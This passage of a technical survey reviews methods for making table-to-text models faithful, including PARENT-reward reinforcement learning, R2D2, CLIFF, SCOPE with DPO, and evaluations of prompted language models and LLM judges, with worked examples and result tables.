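In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text, a program scores it, and training makes the text more or less probable depending on the score. The score doesn't have to change smoothly with the network's parameters, so a metric like PARENT can serve as the reward. A year before the three-branch decoder, Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues tried this on models already trained with maximum likelihood (*PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

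For each table, the model writes two texts. It writes one, $y^c$, by drawing words at random according to their probabilities, and the other, $y^b$, by always taking the most probable word. The reward is the difference between their scores, and it multiplies the log probability of the random text:

$$r = \text{PARENT}(y^c) - \text{PARENT}(y^b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rl}} = -r\sum_{t}\log P(y^c_t \mid y^c_{<t}, T)$$

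Suppose the most probable text ends with "was a drummer in Silkworm" and scores 0.60, while the random text ends with "was a drummer" and scores 0.70. Then $r$ is 0.10, and training makes the shorter text more probable. If the two texts were swapped, $r$ would be −0.10, and training would make the longer text less probable.

This update is called self-critical because it compares the model's output with the model's own best guess. Tables with faithful references are easy to score well on, so without this comparison the model would earn high rewards on them and low rewards on other tables, regardless of what it had learned.

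The full loss is $\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma)\mathcal{L}_{\text{mle}}$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Rebuffel and colleagues left recall against the table out of the reward, because it conflicts with content selection and takes time to compute. They included it again when they evaluated the models:

| Dataset | Model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
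| WikiBio | LSTM | 42.8 | 78.7 | 45.2 | 55.1 |
| WikiBio | LSTM with reward | 44.2 | 80.0 | 46.6 | 56.7 |
| WikiBio | Transformer | 41.1 | 80.0 | 44.3 | 54.7 |
| WikiBio | Transformer with reward | 42.4 | 80.4 | 45.8 | 56.2 |
| WebNLG | LSTM | 54.9 | 73.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| WebNLG | LSTM with reward | 63.2 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| WebNLG | Transformer | 53.5 | 75.2 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| WebNLG | Transformer with reward | 57.1 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 69.0 |

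The reward raised recall significantly in all four comparisons but raised precision significantly in only one, the LSTM on WikiBio. The automatic results are therefore stronger evidence that the reward reduces omissions than that it reduces unsupported additions.

The LSTM's BLEU score on WebNLG rose by 8.3 points, even though BLEU wasn't the reward. PARENT also measures how well the text matches the reference, and the two metrics mostly agree on WebNLG.

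The models didn't get these gains by writing much more or less. The LSTM's sentences on WikiBio grew from 19.2 to 19.8 words. Before the reward training, its precision was lower on texts of more than about 30 words than on shorter ones (77.8 versus 78.8), but afterwards it was 80.0 on both.

In a human evaluation on 100 WikiBio tables, raters judged 72.6% of the rewarded LSTM's sentences factual, compared with 58.3% for an earlier system whose reward was based on BLEU and word importance. Only 32.1% of the references were factual. The earlier system covered slightly more of the table (4.45 cells versus 4.22), probably because its attention had to cover every attribute. The raters didn't see outputs from the LSTM without the reward, so the evaluation doesn't measure how much the reward contributed.

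### How much weight the reward can have

Training with a reward can remove an addition that likelihood training would keep. For the 1,000 infoboxes without an occupation, the likelihood loss is lowest when the model adds "politician" 60% of the time. The expected reward is linear in that probability, so it is highest when the model always adds the word or never does. PARENT precision counts "politician" as correct when the reference contains it, which is 60% of the time. If the rest of the sentence has a precision of 0.8, adding the word lowers the average precision, so the model should never add it. But if 90% of the references named the profession, adding it every time would raise the average.

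The mixed loss gives a result between the two. Suppose that omitting "politician" raises the expected PARENT score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Weight of the reward, $\gamma$ | Best probability of adding "politician" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 0.9987 | 0.04 |

At a weight of 0.9, the likelihood term still largely determines the choice, which may be why precision improved so little. Rebuffel and colleagues first tried 0.9987, a value from work on summarisation. With that weight, the model learned to raise its PARENT score much more, but in ways that made the texts far less fluent and reduced BLEU to less than half of what earlier models had achieved. A weight large enough to remove common additions may therefore also let the model exploit the metric.

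A model rewarded by the metric does not learn to avoid errors the metric misses, such as swapped places of birth and death. The problem is worse for tables about many people. Rebuffel and colleagues point out that on RotoWire, the metric could rate a sentence saying that James Harden scored 20 points highly if any player in the game had scored 20.

### Learning from corrupted references

Rewards depend on a metric that can recognise an unfaithful text. Making an unfaithful text is easier, because it only requires adding an error to a reference. In *R2D2*, Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022) replaced names in the references, then trained T5 to avoid the replacements and to detect them.

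In one example, the table lists Assyrian kings, and the reference ends by naming Puzur-Ashur II as Sargon's successor. The first method replaces this name with another from the same column, such as Erishum I. The second gives an ordinary fine-tuned model the sentence up to the name and lets it continue, which produces "Sargon II". From ToTTo's 120,761 training examples, the first method produces about 1.2 million corrupted sentences and the second about 450,000.

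Unlikelihood training then lowers the probability of the replacements. If $C$ is the set of replaced words in a corrupted text and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to word $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t \in C}\log(1-p_t) - \sum_{t \notin C}\log p_t$$

A replaced word has a loss of 2.3 if its probability is 0.9 and 0.11 if its probability is 0.1. The second sum is the usual loss on the words that are still correct.

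Replacement detection adds a small classifier to the decoder. For each word, it estimates the probability $q_t$ that the word is original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}} = -\sum_t \big[l_t\log q_t + (1-l_t)\log(1-q_t)\big]$$

where $l_t$ is 1 for an original word and 0 for a replaced one. Another version makes one judgement for the whole sentence. The final loss gives equal weight to writing and detecting.

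Nan and colleagues tested this on ToTTo and two other datasets. In FeTaQA, the model answers a question about a Wikipedia table in a full sentence. In LogicNLG, it writes a sentence that follows logically from the table, with no indication of which facts to use. Three people judged 200 outputs per system on each dataset. The "complete" column is the share with at least as many facts as the reference:

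| Dataset | Training | Supported (classifier) | BLEU | Faithful (human) | Complete (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTaQA | Ordinary | 74.8% | 30.5 | 61.3% | 54.8% |
| FeTaQA | R2D2 | 77.9% | 31.5 | 68.7% | 61.8% |
| ToTTo | Ordinary | 90.3% | 48.7 | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| ToTTo | R2D2 | 91.3% | 49.2 | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| LogicNLG | Ordinary | 84.1% | 18.2 | 40.7% | 69.0% |
| LogicNLG | R2D2 | 85.6% | 18.5 | 41.2% | 66.5% |

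The improvement on FeTaQA is clear, but the gains in faithfulness on ToTTo and LogicNLG are small enough to be due to chance. Nan and colleagues suggest that some of the "unfaithful" LogicNLG examples are faithful, because many sentences compare entries in a column and can stay true when one name is replaced with another from that column. On ToTTo, they suspect that most of the remaining errors are wrong relations, such as "won" for "lost", which replacing names doesn't produce.

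The replacements also look more like wrong values than added content. On ToTTo, the share of generated names found in neither the table nor the reference was about the same with R2D2 (4.4%) as without it (4.2%), but on LogicNLG it fell from 11.4% to 5.8% with R2D2.

Most of the benefit may come from unlikelihood training. On FeTaQA, a version without detection matched the classifier score (77.9%) of the best-known version with both losses and nearly matched its BLEU (31.1 versus 31.5).

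The corrupted sentences are also useful for testing metrics. The researchers scored the FeTaQA references before and after corrupting all of them:

| Metric | Original references | Corrupted references |
|---|---|---|
| Share the classifier accepts | 86.2% | 36.2% |
| PARENT | 89.9 | 79.2 |
| BLEU | 100 | 84.4 |
| BERTScore | 100 | 97.7 |

The classifier detected the errors far more often than the overlap metrics did, but it still accepted more than a third of the corrupted sentences, so as a training reward it would often score a wrong name as correct.

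### Separating good and bad texts inside the model

Contrastive learning uses corrupted texts in another way, by making the model represent them differently from good ones. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, developed it for summarisation. Each article has a set $P$ of good summaries, namely the reference and a version of it translated into German and back, and a set $N$ of corrupted ones. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average of the decoder's vectors for summary $i$, passed through a small extra network, the loss for two good summaries $i$ and $j$ is

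$$\ell_{ij} = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)}}{\sum_{k \in P\cup N,\,k\neq i} e^{\text{sim}(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_k)}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. Suppose the two good summaries have a similarity of 0.9 and there is one corrupted summary. If its similarity to summary $i$ is 0.8, the loss is 0.64. If training lowers that similarity to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.22. The usual likelihood loss on the reference stays in place.

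Cao and Wang compared several ways to corrupt a reference summary. One reference describes an owl found emaciated in Flintshire. The first method replaces "Flintshire" with another place from the article, "Bettisfield". Another masks both the condition and the place and has BART fill the gaps without seeing the article, which produces an owl found dead in London. They also used the model's own summaries as counterexamples whenever the model had given a low probability to the start of a name or number.

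That last source worked best on XSum. For 100 articles, judges compared summaries from a model trained with it to summaries from ordinary training, and found them more factual in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. With BART and the same corrupted texts, contrastive learning also scored higher than unlikelihood training on a question-answering metric in 12 of 14 comparisons, though usually by a small margin.

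The low-probability rule doesn't flag unsupported details that the model adds confidently from memory, a gap that matters for tables. In one summary, the model added the first name "Wayne" for the footballer Rooney with a probability of 0.92, although the article didn't give it. A summary whose only additions are of this kind never becomes a counterexample.

The contrastive loss also acts on vectors rather than on word probabilities, so a model could learn to represent faithful and unfaithful texts differently without becoming much less likely to write the unfaithful ones.

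### SCOPE

Duong and colleagues wanted counterexamples that resemble the errors a fine-tuned model really makes. The obvious source is the model's own outputs, but someone would have to find the unfaithful ones. Their method, SCOPE, instead produces errors on purpose by letting the language prior interfere with the writing:

1. Split the training pairs into two halves.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model $p_{\text{LM}}$ on the first half in the ordinary way, which gives a model $p_0$.
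3. Write a noisy text $y^-$ for each table in the second half. At each word, draw from $p_{\text{LM}}$ with probability $\alpha$ and from $p_0$ otherwise. Only $p_0$ sees the table, while $p_{\text{LM}}$ sees just the words so far.
4. Train $p_0$ further on the second half so that it prefers each reference $y$ to the noisy text $y^-$.

The noise in step 3 amounts to

$$y_t^- \sim (1-\alpha_t)\,p_0(\cdot \mid y^-_{<t}, T) + \alpha_t\,p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid y^-_{<t}), \qquad \alpha_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\alpha)$$

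where $\alpha_t$ is 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. The method needs no entity tool, classifier or human labels.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use to train chat models on people's choices between two answers. With $p_\theta$ as the model in training, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid T)}{p_0(y \mid T)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid T)}{p_0(y^- \mid T)}\right)$$

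The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, $p_\theta$ equals $p_0$, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the reference by 2 and lowers that of the noisy text by 18, the gap is 20. Multiplying the gap by $\beta$ gives 2, and the loss falls to 0.13.

The loss depends only on the gap. If the log probability of the reference fell by 5 and that of the noisy text by 25, the loss would also be 0.13, even though the model had become less likely to write the reference.

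### Why the mixing rate has to be moderate

How training goes depends heavily on $\alpha$. One of the paper's tables says that Daniel Henry Chamberlain was the 76th governor of South Carolina and took office on December 1, 1874. These are the noisy texts at different mixing rates:

| $\alpha$ | Content of the noisy text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only facts from the table |
| 0.1 | Adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote |
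| 0.3 | "Daniel P. Chamberlain", elected in 1854 |
| 0.5 | The 7th governor, from December 18, 1974, with an added seat in Congress and an added party |
| 0.7 | Danielle Hatcher Chamberlain, a senator and governor of Mississippi |
| 0.8 | A discovery by a Japanese amateur astronomer |

When $\alpha$ is low, the noisy text is close to what $p_0$ would generate. It shares most of its words and phrases with good texts, so training can hardly make it less probable without also making the reference less probable. In Duong and colleagues' experiments, both probabilities fell, the output became repetitive, and BLEU dropped sharply.

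When $\alpha$ is high, the noisy text has almost nothing to do with the table. The model can recognize the noisy text by topic alone, so the loss falls quickly without the model learning to check details. The scores then return to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

With $\alpha$ between about 0.4 and 0.6, the noisy texts stay on the subject but get many details wrong. On ToTTo with $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of the references held steady while the probability of the noisy texts fell. A rate of 0.5 is less extreme than it sounds, because $p_{\text{LM}}$ conditions on the preceding words, including those that $p_0$ drew from the table, and both models would often produce the same word.

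The range comes from experiments, not theory. The researchers chose the exact value for each model and dataset using validation data, and it was 0.5 for Llama-2-7B on ToTTo. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered the entailment score on ToTTo from 49.2 to 45.8, about the level of ordinary fine-tuning, because a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to $p_0$. Replacing DPO with another preference loss, ORPO, made little difference.

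### Results on four table datasets

The comparison covered ToTTo, WebNLG, FeTaQA and the cleaned version of E2E. The entailment score here is the lowest of all the entailment probabilities in both directions, so a single omitted or unsupported fact can pull it down. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, including the retest of four earlier methods:

| Method | ToTTo | E2E | FeTaQA | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
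| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.42 | 92.62 | 39.06 | 79.36 |
| Context-aware decoding | 46.33 | 92.74 | 39.67 | 79.62 |
| Contrast only when uncertain | 46.36 | 92.66 | 39.23 | 79.54 |
| Critic | 46.22 | 92.70 | 39.10 | 79.47 |
| CLIFF | 46.69 | 92.64 | 39.67 | 79.92 |
| SCOPE | 51.88 | 94.64 | 42.97 | 83.42 |

None of the earlier methods changed the score by more than 0.7 points on any dataset, while SCOPE raised it by between 2.0 and 5.5 points. Among the other models, the clearest exception is context-aware decoding with Llama-2-13B on WebNLG, which raised the score by 2.5 points.

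Duong and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods failed because they were designed for summarisation or for smaller encoder-decoder models. Their reported settings suggest a more direct reason for the decoding rules' failure. They chose each rule's strength by its validation score, and for context-aware decoding on the table datasets the best $\alpha$ was between 0.01 and 0.09, far below the usual 0.5. At 0.01, a word that the table makes seven times as likely gains only 2% relative to other words. Such low values left the rule with almost no effect, presumably because stronger settings did worse.

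GPT-4's comparisons of each method's texts with those from ordinary fine-tuning fit this. On ToTTo, the three decoding rules tied with ordinary fine-tuning in 91% to 94% of pairs. CLIFF did change the outputs, but it won 14.6% of pairs and lost nearly as many, 13.1%. SCOPE won 35.0% and lost 17.7%.

Five people also compared SCOPE's text with text from an ordinarily fine-tuned model for 125 ToTTo tables. They judged SCOPE's text more faithful in 50 pairs (40.0%) and the fine-tuned model's in 19 (15.2%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The other 56 pairs (44.8%) were ties. The judges were told to call a pair a tie if both texts had an error, so the result doesn't show how many of SCOPE's outputs were fully faithful.

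Some of the published examples show typical improvements, though GPT-4 preferred SCOPE's output in all of them. One table gives Ranil Wickremesinghe's share of the vote as 48.43%. The ordinary model wrote that he won the presidential election, while SCOPE wrote only that he received that share. For a pub called The Mill, the ordinary model added an unsupported price range of more than £30, while SCOPE mentioned no price.

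The results for all three models are less uniform:

| Model | Training | ToTTo | E2E | FeTaQA | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | BLEU, ordinary | – | 41.8 | 39.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | BLEU, SCOPE | – | 38.7 | 39.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | Entailment, ordinary | 46.6 | 93.4 | 39.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | Entailment, SCOPE | 54.3 | 91.6 | 41.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | BLEU, ordinary | – | 41.3 | 40.7 | 48.8 |
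| Llama-2-13B | BLEU, SCOPE | – | 39.1 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Entailment, ordinary | 46.7 | 92.6 | 39.9 | 84.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Entailment, SCOPE | 53.5 | 93.4 | 42.0 | 86.4 |
| Mistral-7B | BLEU, ordinary | – | 41.2 | 41.5 | 50.9 |
| Mistral-7B | BLEU, SCOPE | – | 40.4 | 40.3 | 52.2 |

SCOPE lowered BLEU in eight of nine comparisons, which exclude ToTTo because its test set's references aren't public. On E2E with Llama-2-13B, it also lowered the entailment score, from 93.4 to 91.6. According to the p-values in the appendix, this drop is statistically significant, as are seven of the 11 gains. The paper doesn't explain the drop. E2E leaves little room for improvement, since ordinary fine-tuning already scores above 92.

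The PARENT figures also need care. SCOPE raised them by 5.6 points on ToTTo with Llama-2-7B, but Duong and colleagues report only PARENT's recall, which measures how much of the table a text repeats but not whether it adds anything. SCOPE's texts follow the table's wording closely. One begins "The genre of Nord (Year of No Light album)", keeping the page title's bracketed label. Such copying raises recall and probably explains part of the fall in BLEU.

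### When the reference is the unfaithful text

R2D2, CLIFF and SCOPE all treat the reference as the faithful side of each pair. This is reasonable for ToTTo, where annotators removed unsupported phrases, and for WebNLG and the cleaned E2E data. None of the three methods was tested on WikiBio, where most references contain something the infobox doesn't support. Preference training on WikiBio would reward the model for favouring unsupported details such as "Silkworm".

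Common additions could be affected in either direction. If DPO ran until its loss could fall no further, the model's distribution would be

$$p_\theta(y \mid T) \propto p_0(y \mid T)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid T)}{p_{\text{noisy}}(y \mid T)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{noisy}}$ describe how often a text occurs among the references and the noisy texts. Take the 1,000 infoboxes again. The references add "politician" 60% of the time, and so does $p_0$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the result depends on how often the noisy texts add it:

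| Noisy texts with "politician" | Probability after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.02 |

A small difference between the references and the noisy texts determines whether the model almost always adds the word or almost never does. Real training stops long before this point, so the effect would be weaker but in the same direction. If the references never contained the word, the model would learn to leave it out in all three cases.

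Results on the news summaries in XSum give some evidence that SCOPE can work even with noisy references. Many of these references contain unsupported details, yet SCOPE raised an automatic faithfulness score for Llama-2-7B from 56.3 to 65.1, its largest gain for that model apart from the one on medical summaries. The counterexamples used in training probably contained even more unsupported details than the references did. The model's summaries also became much less similar to the references, with ROUGE falling from 34.9 to 27.6.

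With PARENT as the training reward, a shorter sentence that the table fully supports can score higher than one that repeats the reference's unsupported additions. Training therefore doesn't assume that the reference is better than the model's own text, but it does need a metric that scores supported text higher than unsupported text.

### Rewards and preference pairs in 2025 and 2026

Much recent reinforcement learning on tables rewards correct answers to questions, which a program can easily check. *Reasoning-Table* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) included ToTTo among its 15 datasets. Its model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes out its reasoning before the sentence. The training method, GRPO, generates 16 outputs for each table and favours those with a higher reward than the rest of the group. For ToTTo, an output earns a reward of 1 if its BLEU score against the reference reaches a threshold, and 0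 otherwise, plus a small bonus for the right format.

| Model | BLEU on ToTTo |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without training on ToTTo | 13.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on examples with reasoning | 19.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 23.7 |
| Reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning | 28.4 |
| GPT-4o without training on ToTTo | 17.2 |

Reinforcement learning clearly raised BLEU, but BLEU was the reward, and Lei and colleagues report no measure of faithfulness for these texts. Merimi and colleagues found on the same dataset that texts closer to the references aren't reliably more faithful. A threshold makes this worse, because once a text passes it, correcting a wrong name doesn't increase the reward. In R2D2's test, references with a wrong name still scored 84 BLEU. The BLEU scores in the table are far below the 48.7 of R2D2's ordinary T5 model, so the two studies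 probably prepared the input or calculated BLEU differently.

A reward can also check which cells the model used. *MERIT* (2026), a system that answers questions about images of tables, has separate rewards for the cells it cites, its calculation, its answer and its format. The reward for cells is

$$r_{\text{evi}} = \frac{2N_{\text{match}}}{N_{\text{pred}} + N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{pred}}$ is the number of cells the model cites, $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number it should cite, and $N_{\text{match}}$ is the number in both. If it cites four cells, including two of the three correct ones, the reward is 4/7, or 0.57. ToTTo's highlighted cells could provide the correct list for a table-to-text version. But the right citations wouldn't prevent a model from writing that Western Province won a match it lost.

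*HARPO* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward that discourages hallucination in general text. Training starts with mostly creative writing and gradually shifts to tasks that require faithfulness, so that the model keeps its range of expression. PARENT training had a related problem with fluency, and keeping the likelihood loss controlled it.

Preference training has continued mainly in summarisation. *TrueBrief* (2026) creates unfaithful texts by changing entities in reference summaries and adding outside information. It reports that DPO helped models with fewer than 3 billion parameters the most, and that DPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as models grew. On ToTTo, SCOPE instead gained more with the larger Llama model, 7.7 points at 13 billion parameters compared with 5.5 at 7 billion. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and the two papers use different tasks and counterexamples.

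A checker that labels individual facts could replace both the overlap reward and the assumption that references are faithful. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues propose using XQDT's labels as feedback for correcting texts. The choice of checker matters a lot. On their artificial WebNLG errors, prompted GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 82 for omitted facts but only 18 for extra ones. A model trained on its labels would learn to include the table's facts, but its additions would often go unpenalized.

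## Large language models given tables in a prompt

The training methods above each fit a model to one dataset. A user can instead put the table in a prompt and ask a general-purpose language model for a description.

Giving the table in a prompt removes one cause of additions. In the 1,000-infobox example, nothing trains the model to add "politician" to 60% of the texts. But the model still has a language prior because its pretraining included many biographies, and it may have memorised facts about the person that aren't in the table.

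The prompt also has to specify whether the model should mention every record or just the important ones, because the model has no other guide to content selection. Demonstrations can help, but in the diffusion-model study on ToTTo, entailment scores fell when the prompt included them.

A prompted model doesn't learn the style of the references, so a low BLEU score is weak evidence that its output is poor. Its pretraining data may also contain the public test sets. Researchers therefore often collect new data and compare each text directly with its input.

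### New data and the open models of 2024

In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) tested three open models with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 for comparison, by prompting them with downloaded data they were unlikely to have seen. The data included 100 test inputs from each of five areas: weather, mobile phones, ice hockey games, health statistics and Wikidata entries.

Crowd workers and GPT-4 separately marked the words that were wrong in each text. In the example from the workers' instructions, the data list a Nokia 3310 with a 320x240 display in black, blue and grey. A text that gives the display as 320x320 contradicts the data. "Produced in Finland" can't be checked against the data, and "available in black color" is misleading.

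| Model | Any error: people | Any error: GPT-4 | Contradicts the data (people) | Can't be checked (people) | Errors per text (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.6% | 94.0% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 3.2 |
| Mistral | 81.2% | 93.0% | 53.6% | 49.6% | 3.9 |
| Zephyr | 75.6% | 89.4% | 46.8% | 42.2% | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 75.8% | 38.0% | 28.8% | 1.4 |

The paper reports that more than 80% of the open models' texts contained an error. This is true of the three models on average, but not of Zephyr in the human evaluation. The figure also counts bad grammar and repetition as errors, though human annotators marked such problems in at most 14% of any model's texts. Omissions aren't counted, because the annotators could mark only words that were in the text.

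The kind and number of errors depended on the input. Descriptions of Wikidata entries, which are simple inputs, averaged 1.01 uncheckable claims and only 0.11 contradictions each. Weather forecasts, the longest texts, averaged more than eight errors each.

Some errors came from gaps in the input. When the data didn't give a unit, such as km/h or m/s for wind speed, the models guessed one. Kasner and Dušek therefore added the units, a fix similar to adding chart titles, which helped with the Statista data. They also tried putting an example text in the prompt without its data, but the models copied names from it into their own texts. Stressing accuracy in the instruction didn't prevent errors either.

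### Short lists of facts in 2026

Newer models do much better on short inputs. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 2,847 sets of one to nine triples. The facts came from questions Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local topics, so the models were less likely to have memorised them.

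The sets come in factual, counterfactual and fictional versions. In the counterfactual version, the researchers replaced names and values with others of the same type, and in the fictional version they used invented ones. The design follows the 2024 shared task of GEM, a research initiative on evaluating text generation. In one example from that task, the factual version gives Barack Obama's birth year as 1961, the counterfactual version assigns 1961 to Lady Gaga, and the fictional version has an invented person born in 4397.

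Each model described every set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Its instructions were to express all the facts, add nothing and keep every number as given. Another language model, Kimi K3, then scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. A 5 means the text contains every fact and nothing unsupported, and a 4 allows one small error.

| Model | All inputs | One fact | Four to nine facts |
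|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.96 | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.90 | 4.95 | 4.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.93 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.84 | 4.93 | 4.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 4.77 | 4.80 | 4.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.46 | 4.67 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.05 |
| Tiny Aya 3.35B | 3.66 | 3.73 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.25 |

According to Kimi, the two models with more than 100 billion parameters added unsupported content in about 0.6% to 0.7% of their texts and left out a fact in 0.3% to 0.5%. The three smallest models added unsupported content in 4% to 13% and left out a fact in 7% to 10%.

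However, much of the gap between large and small models is due to language. In English, the large models averaged 4.97 and the small models 4.70. In Upper Sorbian, the large models averaged 4.85 and the small models only 1.43. The small models often wrote in the wrong language there or just copied the triples, and the scoring rules give such texts a 1 even if the facts are right.

The examples also show how strict an error count can be. Given a triple that listed neurology as a man's field, Gemma 4 31B wrote that he is a neurologist, and a judge marked this as an error. Lebret and colleagues had accepted almost the same inference, from "computer science" to "computer scientist", as correct.

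### Inputs that contradict the model's memory

A model may write a memorised fact even when the input contradicts it, which researchers call a context-memory conflict. This would be a serious problem for a table-to-text system, because the entries a model is most likely to replace are the surprising ones, and those may be new information or the reason for writing the text.

Kochelka and colleagues found some clear cases of models not reporting the facts in their input. When an input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the actual year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not been born yet. When an input gave Austria's short name as "PIENAP", Tiny Aya wrote a general description of Austria instead.

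Such cases hardly affected the averages. These are Kimi's scores for the 912 sets that exist in all three versions:

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |

Overall, counterfactual inputs lowered the score by 0.049 points and fictional ones by 0.030. An invented name can't contradict anything a model has memorised, so unfamiliar input alone may explain more than half of the counterfactual drop. Conflict with memory may explain the remaining 0.02 points or so.

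A conflict can occur only if the model has memorised the true fact, and the models probably often hadn't. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the large models were right only 52% to 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Better-known facts might therefore produce a stronger effect, as the date of the battle suggests. But the medium-sized models scored slightly higher on inputs they had classified as counterfactual (4.80) than on those they had classified as factual (4.72), whereas a conflict should make the counterfactual scores lower.

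The researchers also tried a prompt telling the models to treat every triple as true, even if it contradicted what they had learned. The average score changed by only −0.012, and nearly half of the texts stayed exactly the same. Llama 4 Scout's score fell by 0.188, although the largest score changes came from formatting in Upper Sorbian.

### How a judge can create a finding

The size of the counterfactual effect depends on which model scores the texts. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same texts, the counterfactual penalty was 0.177, more than three times the penalty with Kimi as the judge. A study that used only DeepSeek as the judge could have reported a clear conflict between input and memory.

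Kochelka and colleagues chose between judges by comparing them with their own labels for 540 texts, which they also used to tune the judge's prompt, and for 108 others that they labelled later. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and a larger penalty for larger differences:

| Judge | Tuning sample | Held-out sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
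| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human labels but was too expensive to run on all 102,492 texts. DeepSeek's scores on the first sample were within one point of the human scores 81% of the time, which might have looked good enough if the researchers had not also tested it on held-out texts. Its agreement dropped on those texts, probably because they had tuned the prompt with DeepSeek on the first sample.

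Kimi is also biased toward factual inputs. On the labelled texts, it scored factual inputs 0.35 points higher than the researchers did, but counterfactual inputs only 0.16 points higher. This difference of 0.19 is about four times the counterfactual penalty of 0.049. The labelled sample contains an unusually large share of bad texts, so the bias may be smaller in the full data, but it could easily account for the penalty.

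The low rate of unsupported content is even more dependent on the judge. These are the shares for the large models, grouped by how the model itself had classified the input:

| Judge | Classified as factual | Classified as fictional | Classified as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 3.2% | 7.0% | 10.7% |

DeepSeek found fewer omissions than Kimi, at 0.1% to 0.2%. Kochelka and colleagues consider these labels less stable than the scores and don't treat either set as true error rates. Kimi is the better judge overall, but it is more lenient than the human annotators, so the true rate of additions may be above 0.7%.

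Language models often rate generated text more generously than people do. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings with the average ratings of four language models. On a scale of 1 to 7 for including all the information, the system that omitted least on DBpedia facts received 5.75 from people and 6.78 from the models. People and models ranked the systems in much the same order, so the models' ratings were more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a system was good enough.

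### Counting, comparing and larger tables

A model can restate up to nine facts without counting rows, comparing values or choosing among hundreds of records. Eida and colleagues studied quantified statements, which test counting and comparison. Their tables have only 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns, but a claim about "most patients" requires the model to check a whole column.

| Model | True according to the code | True according to people |
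|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89.0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 96.5% |

These figures are for the 30 tables per model that people checked. GPT-OSS 120B, which had the highest faithfulness score on the Czech and Slovak facts, still made a false claim in 3.5% of its statements. If its errors were independent, about half of all 20-statement lists would contain at least one false claim ($1 - 0.965^{20} \approx 0.51$).

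Some of the difference in accuracy between models may come from the kinds of statements they write. GPT-OSS 20B relied more heavily on statements about "all" rows than the other models did, while the less accurate Llama models used a wider range of quantifiers. GPT-OSS 20B also produced usable results for only 78 of the 100 tables, and some reasoning models ran out of tokens before writing any statements.

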